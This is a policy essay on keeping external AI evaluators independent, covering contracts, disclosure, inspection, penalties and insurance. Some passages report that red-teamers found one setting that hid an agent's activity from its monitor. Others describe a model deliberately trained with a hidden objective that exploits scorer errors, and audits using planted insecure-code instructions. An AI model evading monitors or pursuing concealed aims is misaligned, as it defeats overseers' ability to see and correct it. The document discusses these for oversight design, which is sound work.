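An earlier American standard would suit AI better. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, a private body that then set rules for auditors, decided that a firm could keep a client that hired one of its staff if it took steps that effectively removed the risk. An AI evaluator whose employee joins a developer should have someone else recheck that person's recent work on the developer. It should replace any secret test questions the person has seen, because those questions could help the developer prepare. The developer should keep its new employee away from the evaluator's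 assessments for a year. Anyone at the evaluator who starts discussing a job with the developer should stop evaluating it immediately, whether or not an offer follows.

Moves from developers to evaluators need a limit too. The European Union makes the official inspectors of audit firms wait three years before they inspect a former employer. In AI, a wait that long would span about 18 model releases and exclude many of the people who best understand a developer's systems. One year is more realistic for AI evaluators, provided they have sold their shares in the developer and never assess anything they helped build. During that year they could advise the evaluation team on where to look for problems, but not help decide its conclusions. The EU similarly allows the authorities that oversee auditors to consult practising auditors as experts, but not to let them take part in decisions.

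## Settling access, publication and disclosure in the contract

An evaluator with an independent income and a new lead evaluator every two years still can't test a model that the developer won't show it. Access can therefore influence an evaluator in the same way as a payment. Suppose an evaluator raises $3 million a year in grants because it tests unreleased models, and would lose that money if it lost early access. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing access from 5% to 25%, the report's expected cost to the evaluator is 20% × $3 million, or $600,000 a year, even if the developer has never paid the evaluator anything.

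### How companies rewarded friendly analysts

Until 2000, executives of American listed companies could give selected analysts important news before the public. An analyst who got a hint about next quarter's profits could forecast them better than one who didn't. The SEC worried that analysts were writing favourable reports to keep this access.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission banned selective disclosure with Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000. A company that deliberately gives important information to an analyst or investor must publish it at the same time. If an executive reveals such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly, generally within 24 hours.

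In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006), Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto tested whether managers had rewarded favourable analysts. Before the rule, analysts who issued more favourable recommendations then improved at forecasting the company's earnings relative to less favourable analysts, which suggests that managers were telling them more. The advantage disappeared after the rule took effect.

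But managers still controlled other kinds of access. William Mayew's *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) found that analysts who rated a company favourably were more likely to get to ask a question on its public earnings calls. *Casting Conference Calls* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Dong Lou and Christopher Malloy, found that companies that called mainly on optimistic analysts tended to do worse later, as one would expect if they were avoiding awkward questions. Analysts also still valued private contact with management. The 365 analysts surveyed for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015), by Lawrence Brown and colleagues, rated it as more useful than their own primary research.

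The rule removed one reward, and managers kept the ones it didn't cover. A contract would have the same weakness if it guaranteed an AI evaluator access to the model but left staff interviews and early versions to the developer's discretion.

### How developers can use access

A developer may influence an evaluator's findings without making any threats. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their access, even if nobody censors them. They also cite work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues on researchers who risk losing access or facing legal threats after probing a model.

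Adan and colleagues examined 12 African AI evaluation projects. They rated independence as partial for four teams that designed their own tests but relied at least partly on short-term credits or computing from outside providers. They rated it as high for two teams that designed their tests and controlled their resources, through a grant or their own machines. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. The definition is reasonable, because an evaluator whose credits expire can't check whether the developer fixed a problem.

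### What the contract should contain

A client could start from the terms below and adjust the time limits to the job.

| Clause | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Scope | The contract names the risks or claims under test. The evaluator chooses the methods and may ask for more access if it finds something unexpected. The developer gives written reasons for any refusal. |
| Model version | The developer identifies every version it supplies, with its safeguards and tools, and tells the evaluator how the released model differs. |
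| Time | The testing period starts when access works, and any interruption extends it. |
| Redaction | The developer has ten working days to request cuts on grounds listed in the contract. |
| Statement on redactions | The evaluator may say how much the developer removed, on what grounds and whether it affected the conclusions. |
| Conclusions | The developer may correct facts and publish a reply, but may not change or block the findings. |
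| Pay | No fee, credit, future contract or future access depends on the result. |
| Recusal | Anyone with shares in the developer or a competitor, or in job talks with either, leaves the team. |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer gives 90 days' written notice with a reason, which the evaluator may publish. Access continues through the next major release. |
| Legal protection | The developer promises not to sue the evaluator or suspend its accounts for good-faith testing within the scope. |

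The right to ask for more access matters because evaluators can't predict what they will find. While red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring system, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity so that the monitor never saw it. METR considered some of the vulnerabilities it found very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer grant every access request unless it has a specific reason not to, and that evaluators get the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff.

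The version clause should cover models the developer uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator and would benefit if developers accepted this argument, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

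Evaluators also need a way to extend the work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating that incident. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days and let the evaluators address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Under a stricter contract, they might have had to publish with those limitations. A developer could also refuse an extension when the evidence becomes embarrassing, so the contract should let the evaluator extend the work by a set number of days without the developer's permission.

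#### Redactions and vetoes

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A report on a weak safeguard might show attackers how to defeat it. It is hard to write grounds for redaction that protect such details without also letting developers hide bad news.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is too broad, because it could cover a finding that a company's best model is unsafe, which could cost the company billions of dollars. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, has a narrower list, limited to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information,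 individual privacy, security and public safety. A contract should use the narrower list and name someone outside both organisations to settle disputes quickly.

Even justified redactions can mislead readers who don't know what is missing. In its report on AI agents inside four companies, METR addressed this by stating that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that it considered the question and was free to answer it.

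Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings but would have to let the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the work. This might persuade a reluctant developer to host a first trial. It would also give the evaluator a reason to soften the draft, since a harsh report might never appear. Suppose ten developers host reviews, five reviews are unfavourable and the developers block three of those. Readers would see five favourable reports out of seven. From a public notice of each blocked report, they would learn that it existed but not what it contained. An exit clause is therefore acceptable in a pilot, but not in an evaluation that the public will rely on.

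#### Pay, access and enforcement

The Forum's letter rules out "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". The contract should define future access as a reward, because a developer might otherwise argue that it has no obligation to give anyone access to its next model.

If the contract guarantees access through the next release, the developer can't withhold that model in response to a harsh report. This doesn't protect access to later models, so the guarantee should renew with each release unless the developer gives notice. The developer needs the right to suspend access immediately, but only if it has evidence that the evaluator leaked secrets or went beyond the agreed tests. A neutral person should review any suspension within days, because otherwise a developer could use a minor security complaint to get rid of a strict evaluator.

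All these terms are hard to enforce. An evaluator that sues a developer will probably never work with it again, and damages can't replace a test the evaluator didn't get to run. The most useful remedy is the right to announce publicly how the developer broke the contract, despite any confidentiality agreement. Using that right costs almost nothing, and a developer that wants credit for outside testing has a reason to avoid such an announcement.

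### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The nearest existing standard is AEF-1, written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues and published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. It includes a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so evaluators largely wrote the standard for themselves.

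As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 requires:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put open-ended questions to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- the evaluator's control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

AEF-1 also states that the developer should not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It covers pay that depends on results and the recusal of conflicted staff, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts.

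These conditions are demanding by current standards. Adan and colleagues compared eight African evaluations with AEF-1 and found that none documented all of the conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is still too weak, and gives examples of recent jobs it misses. In one case, Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and was credited for work on METR's report on the four companies, including OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job at OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Adding a look-back period to AEF-1 would be an easy way to fix this gap.

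Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. He argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's power to withhold later models. In one sense he is right, because the checklist covers a single evaluation and evaluators feel pressure because they hope to be invited to the next one. Only a promise by the developer can reduce that pressure. In its September 2026 letter, the Forum asked companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings and called for funding that would continue after them. The letter doesn't specify a notice period or guarantee access to the next model, so a client should add both to AEF-1.

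### What evaluation reports leave out

A good contract helps outsiders only if they know what is in it. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) read 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and early 2025. They scored how fully each report described the circumstances of its evaluation, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account).

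| What the report should describe | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them, and their conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Three gave details about the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, but these details were mostly about people hired so that the model could be compared with humans, not about the evaluators. No report listed the changes to the model that would make its findings out of date.

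Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, so a low score doesn't mean that the evaluation was bad. Some evaluators may have had excellent terms that they didn't think to mention. One interviewee said that report writers sometimes lacked time, or believed that the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. Most of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined didn't call for this information either. Eight called for information about conflicts and selection, and two for information about access.

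AEF-1 came out later, so reports by the evaluators that adopted it should now do better on these points. Technical reporting more broadly remains poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

A report also needs to say more than that the evaluator had access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. A developer could give an evaluator a desk, a laptop and dozens of meetings without showing it the one system that mattered. The report should therefore list what the evaluator asked for, what it received, what the developer refused and which conclusions rest on evidence the evaluator checked itself rather than on the developer's word.

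### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In the best-known dispute over disclosure, the contract kept OpenAI's support for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark secret. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of its problems, which could take expert mathematicians hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

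Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not been open with them about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

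Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to the problems until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

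Epoch set out the terms later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a final set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Besiroglu had also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. But outsiders couldn't verify that OpenAI kept it, and a developer that can read the answers can benefit in other ways, such as by noticing which kinds of problem its model fails and finding similar ones for training. OpenAI had also published its score before Epoch could test o3 independently.

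Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. The December score of 25% could still have been accurate. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December. But anyone who took the 25% as a description of the product would have been badly misled. If OpenAI had specified the version and test conditions alongside the score, readers could have avoided that mistake.

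Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. The held-back solutions also give it some protection against a model that has learned the answers. Both changes are sensible and belong in the original contract for any benchmark that a developer pays for. No evaluator should agree to keep its funder secret from the contributors whose work and reputation make the test credible.

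### Whether disclosure helps the reader

Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part, but it might not have helped readers judge OpenAI's score, because people are poor at correcting for a conflict of interest even when they know about it.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each participant a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Only some participants were told about the conflict of interest this created.

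| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers inflated their advice by about $4 more. Participants discounted it by only about $3 more, so their estimates were higher and less accurate than those of participants who didn't know about the conflict, and the advisers earned more. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

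The same researchers found similar effects with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but other experiments suggest the harm depends on the setting. The title of Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters's 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, states its result. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009) that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also punish the adviser. That is a reason to give relying parties some way to act on what they learn, such as refusing further reports from an evaluator.

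Disclosure can also change which conflicts people accept. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. An AI evaluator may similarly turn down a developer's free credits or sell its shares in the company if it expects to have to list them on the first page of its report. This benefit doesn't depend on readers correcting for the evaluator's bias.

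The evidence is mixed on whether specialists use disclosures better than students guessing at coins. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder as when it named a public agency. The doctors' scepticism was not very discriminating, because they marked down well-designed trials as well as poor ones. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues tested peer reviewers at a medical journal. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures rated papers about the same as reviewers who did not.

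A specialist in AI testing can use a report's disclosures to check its results instead of adjusting a score by instinct. If the report discloses that the developer supplied the test set-up, the specialist can rerun the test with a different one. If it discloses that the developer saw the questions, the specialist can write new ones and compare the results. The report must therefore give specific facts, such as the size of the fee, the version tested and the reasons for each redaction, because a general statement that "conflicts may exist" gives specialists nothing to check.

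When an evaluator discloses a conflict, readers without that expertise should look for a second result from an evaluator without the same tie, and postpone any decision that depends on the score until they have one. This is safer than guessing how many points to subtract from the score.

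## Checking evaluators' work and penalising bad work

Most AI evaluations have no second result for readers to compare with the first. An independent body could instead check a sample of each evaluator's work and penalise evaluators who did it badly. Finance adopted this approach late because many people expected gatekeepers' concern for their reputations to make such checks unnecessary.

### Why reputation did not keep rating agencies honest

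Investors who lost faith in Moody's or S&P had few other agencies to use. From 1975 the SEC based some of its rules on ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators followed. By the end of 2002 the SEC recognised only three agencies. A pension fund that had to hold highly rated bonds needed ratings from at least one of them, whatever it thought of their accuracy. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies were in effect selling a "regulatory license", because a good rating gave investors permission to buy.

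The fees from mortgage securities were also large and immediate, while any damage to an agency's reputation would come years later. By then the managers who had won the business might have collected their bonuses and left. The damage proved modest, since S&P and Moody's still dominate the market.

AI evaluators could gain similar protection if a law made developers hire from a short list of licensed organisations. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that fear of a damaged reputation or a lost licence would keep evaluators strict, because developers' preference for lenient ones would probably outweigh both.

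### How the United States inspects auditors

Before 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the job to the PCAOB, which inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. An inspection works as follows:

1. The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect. At a large firm it takes about 55, partly by risk and partly at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*.
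2. Inspectors read the files and question the audit team. They concentrate on the areas most likely to contain mistakes and do not repeat the whole audit.
3. If they decide that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, they report this in Part I.A, the most serious category.
4. The PCAOB publishes the report without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

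The four largest firms had Part I.A findings in 26% of their inspected audits for 2022 and 2023, and in 20% for 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). These rates don't measure how many companies published false accounts, because an auditor can gather too little evidence for accounts that are correct (Center for Audit Quality, *PCAOB Inspection Reports*). The Center, which is the auditors' trade body, adds that the inspected audits may not represent the rest. It has an interest in saying so, but it is right that a sample weighted towards risky audits can't show how common bad audits are. The PCAOB could give a better estimate by reporting the randomly chosen audits separately.

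Firms also prepare for inspections. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that firms work out which clients the inspectors are likely to choose and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers". This probably improves the riskiest audits, but it also makes the inspected files look better than the others. KPMG went further by recruiting PCAOB staff, obtaining confidential lists of planned inspections and revising the files. In 2019 it agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and over employees' cheating in training exams. Anyone who checks AI evaluators should therefore choose the sample after the evaluators have handed in their work.

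Most studies find that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of US-listed companies who could be inspected with those who could not. According to *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but American evidence is similar. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

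Clients seem to have paid less attention to the inspection reports. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that audit firms gained or lost business depending on their results. If so, auditors improved because they feared the inspectors, and publishing the reports alone would have achieved little.

### The PCAOB in 2026

The six largest audit firms' inspection results improved again in the latest annual PCAOB reports (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Fewer findings could mean better audits or gentler inspections, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

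The PCAOB is loosening some of its oversight while its budget shrinks. It has proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Its penalties in auditing cases fell by half in 2025 to $17.6 million, although this was still above the average for the previous five years (JD Supra, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*).

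Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026) describes the largest change, which is still under discussion. Inspections would centre on each firm's system of quality control, which would determine how many individual audits the inspectors review. One fault in that system can spoil hundreds of audits, so checking the system makes sense. But a firm can have excellent written procedures and ignore them under pressure from a client, and the evidence of that would be in the audit files. An overseer of AI evaluators should likewise keep examining finished evaluations, however good an evaluator's procedures look.

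### Suing the rating agencies

American rating agencies avoided most lawsuits by arguing that a rating was an opinion, which the constitution protects as free speech. Courts often agreed when an agency had made its rating public. In 2009 a federal judge in New York rejected the defence in a case about securities that banks had sold privately to a small group of investors.

Congress tried to go further in 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption, so that an agency whose rating appeared in the prospectus for a public sale could be liable as an expert, as an auditor is. But the law also requires an expert's written consent before a prospectus can quote it, and the agencies refused to give theirs. SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities to include the ratings. Sellers could not obey both rules, and public sales of new asset-backed securities stopped. In July 2010, after Ford's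 finance company asked for help, SEC staff promised that for six months they would not act against sellers that left the ratings out. In November they extended the promise indefinitely.

The agencies won because the market depended on them and they could refuse to take part. Specialised AI evaluators are scarce enough to do the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with little capital may decline to examine the riskiest systems if they face liability out of proportion to their fees. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that auditor and developer don't both escape responsibility for the same harm.

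Governments had more success than private investors. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013. S&P argued that its statements about its own objectivity were too vague for investors to rely on, but the judge let the case proceed. In 2015 S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and in 2017 Moody's paid nearly $864 million in a similar settlement. Neither company admitted breaking the law, but S&P acknowledged evidence that concern for its business with issuers had influenced decisions about updating its models, and Moody's acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than the one it published.

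These were large sums, but the companies paid them about a decade after the ratings. The cost fell on whoever owned the shares by then, while the analysts and managers who had benefited kept their bonuses.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters leniency only if its expected cost exceeds the gain:

penalty > gain from leniency ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a lenient report is worth $1 million to the evaluator in future contracts, as in the earlier example of a developer that chooses whom to rehire. To make leniency unprofitable, the penalty must exceed $10 million if an overseer detects it 10% of the time, but only $2 million if the overseer detects it half the time.

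Overseers also penalise some honest reports by mistake. If they penalise 2% of honest reports and detect 10% of lenient ones, leniency raises the chance of a penalty by only eight percentage points, so the penalty has to be higher to deter it.

| Chance of detecting leniency | Penalty needed if honest evaluators are safe | Penalty needed with 2% false accusations | Expected cost to an honest evaluator per report |
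|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $12.5 million | $250,000 |
| 50% | $2 million | $2.1 million | $42,000 |

The figures in the last column are a reason to spend money on detection instead of relying on huge fines. An honest evaluator might accept an expected loss of $42,000 on a $2 million contract, but an expected loss of $250,000 could drive it out of the field.

Large fines also can't deter an evaluator that is unable to pay them, and Koivula and Tlaie describe many of the organisations that assess AI as relatively small. A nonprofit with $1.5 million in the bank loses at most $1.5 million, whether the fine is $2 million or $10 million. With a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss is $150,000, far less than the $1 million it gains from a lenient report. A fine could deter it only if the overseer caught more than two-thirds of such reports.

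Other penalties suit small nonprofits better. An administrator could hold back part of the fee until someone has checked the work. An overseer could bar the person who led a dishonest evaluation from leading another, which would hurt even if the organisation had no money. Assigning evaluators would also help, by removing most of the $1 million gain.

### Repeating tests and planting faults

An overseer can catch more lenient reports, for roughly the same amount of work, by spreading its checks across all of them. Suppose an evaluator has softened ten tests in each report, and repeating a softened test exposes the problem half the time. If the overseer repeats a random fifth of all tests, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, each softened test has a 10% chance of exposure. The chance of catching at least one of the ten in a given report is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the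 overseer instead repeats every test in a fifth of the reports, it will catch only about 20% of the lenient reports.

The evaluator must keep the prompts, the model's answers and the scoring rules, and the developer must keep the tested version available. The overseer can then rerun fixed tests. For tests that depend on judgement, a second team can score the original answers without seeing the first team's marks. Honest experts will sometimes disagree, so one different score proves little. If an evaluator's scores repeatedly favour its clients, the overseer should investigate.

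A repeated test may still miss a fault that neither team knows how to find. An overseer can measure how well evaluators find faults by planting some in models, such as a hidden instruction to write insecure code for certain users. It gives evaluators a mix of faulty and clean models without saying which are which. The share of planted faults that an evaluator finds is its detection rate. The overseer uses the clean models to measure how often the evaluator raises false alarms, because an evaluator that called every model faulty would otherwise get a perfect score.

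Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, so a low detection rate may reflect limited access as well as poor skill.

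Testing an evaluator on one model with a planted fault can't establish its detection rate, and even 20 such models give only a rough estimate. An evaluator that found 16 of the 20 faults would score 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. The results are therefore better for identifying very weak evaluators than for ranking good ones.

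An evaluator that knows it is taking an exam has no client to please, so open exams can't detect catering to clients. To test for that, a cooperating developer would have to submit some faulty models as ordinary paid work. If an evaluator reported 80% of the faults in open exams but only 50% in paid work, the gap would suggest catering, provided the faults were equally difficult to find and the sample was large enough.

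### Publishing errors and withdrawing licences

An overseer should publish the errors it finds, along with how serious each was, how many evaluations the organisation completed and whether it reported the error itself. The busiest evaluator would tend to look the worst if the number of evaluations were left out, and evaluators would have a reason to hide mistakes if they got no credit for reporting them. Britain already makes rating agencies report errors to their regulator. The FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) requires prompt notice of any error in a method or its application, even if it changed no rating. Agencies must also test their methods against past results, and the regulator may make spot checks. The error reports go to the regulator, not the public, so an AI register would need to add a requirement to publish them.

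The most severe penalty is to withdraw an evaluator's licence, but an overseer may not dare to use it when there are few evaluators. Arthur Andersen stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing the investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Its loss reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four, and prosecutors who pursue one of those four have to consider the effects of leaving only three.

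An AI overseer could avoid this choice by licensing evaluators separately for each kind of test. It could then stop an evaluator from assessing biological risks while letting it continue to assess cybersecurity. It could also suspend a licence until the evaluator passes a new round of planted-fault tests. The overseer should permanently withdraw a licence for deliberate dishonesty or repeated failure, but not for an honest judgement that later events proved wrong.

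### Assurance levels and an overseer for AI auditors

An overseer can't fairly blame an auditor for missing something the audit couldn't have found. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels help to define what a given audit could be expected to find.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
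| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety practices and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

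An auditor who overlooked cherry-picked results would deserve criticism at the second level but perhaps not at the first, where auditors take much of what the company says on trust. Higher levels, which involve stronger claims, also require more independence. From the third level up, funding must come from someone other than the audited company, and the fourth level requires several independently chosen teams.

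Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them or withdraw their credentials, under government-approved standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Recent cuts at the PCAOB strengthen the case for involving more than one government. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality, including how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

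Weil objects that an overseer able to second-guess technical judgements would need the expertise that governments lack. If a government had it, there would be less reason to hire private evaluators. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe enough to release, but less serious for repeated tests and planted faults, because the overseer already has an answer to compare with the evaluator's.

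### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil's alternative, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would pay when a developer's AI harmed someone, so it would want an accurate evaluation before setting the premium. It could employ specialists or hire an independent evaluator, and could refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixed a fault. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge any model itself.

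Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who want strict testing. A rogue AI model, however, may harm people who never bought or used it.

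Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $300 million, and a lenient evaluation puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1% when it is really 3%. The insurer would undercharge by about $6 million a year, so it would gladly spend $1 million on a better audit. It would also probably drop an evaluator that misled it by being too lenient, which clients rarely do.

The plan depends on courts making developers pay for harm. Weil and Arnold argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance probably won't work without such liability. Support for liability may be growing. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety.

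#### Rare catastrophes

Insurers have little incentive to look for very unlikely disasters. If a policy pays at most $300 million and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, the same insurer expects to lose only $30,000 a year from it. That holds whether the damage would be $1 billion or $16 trillion, Weil's figure for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. A $1 million audit for that risk alone would waste the insurer's money, even though it would be worthwhile for the public.

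Weil accepts that insurers would neglect such risks. He would make them disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the worst dangers. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of cover, with compulsory private insurance first, then an industry pool for recurring losses and government-backed cover for extreme ones. The upper layers would help victims, but government cover for the worst losses would give private insurers even less reason to investigate those risks.

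Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he finished the underlying research before joining it. The nuclear case shows that insurers can estimate a rare risk well, but nuclear insurers were studying a fairly stable technology.

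#### Poor data

Insurers have little experience of what AI failures cost. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) compares losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not claiming at the same time.

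Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses, and can charge more when they are unsure. Trout adds that testers can attack an AI system cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a reactor. He also argues that crude premiums based on a company's size and activity would still discourage excessive risk. But such premiums would not reward a developer for hiring a strict evaluator. To improve evaluation, premiums have to depend on the evaluator's findings.

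#### Insurers that leave the market

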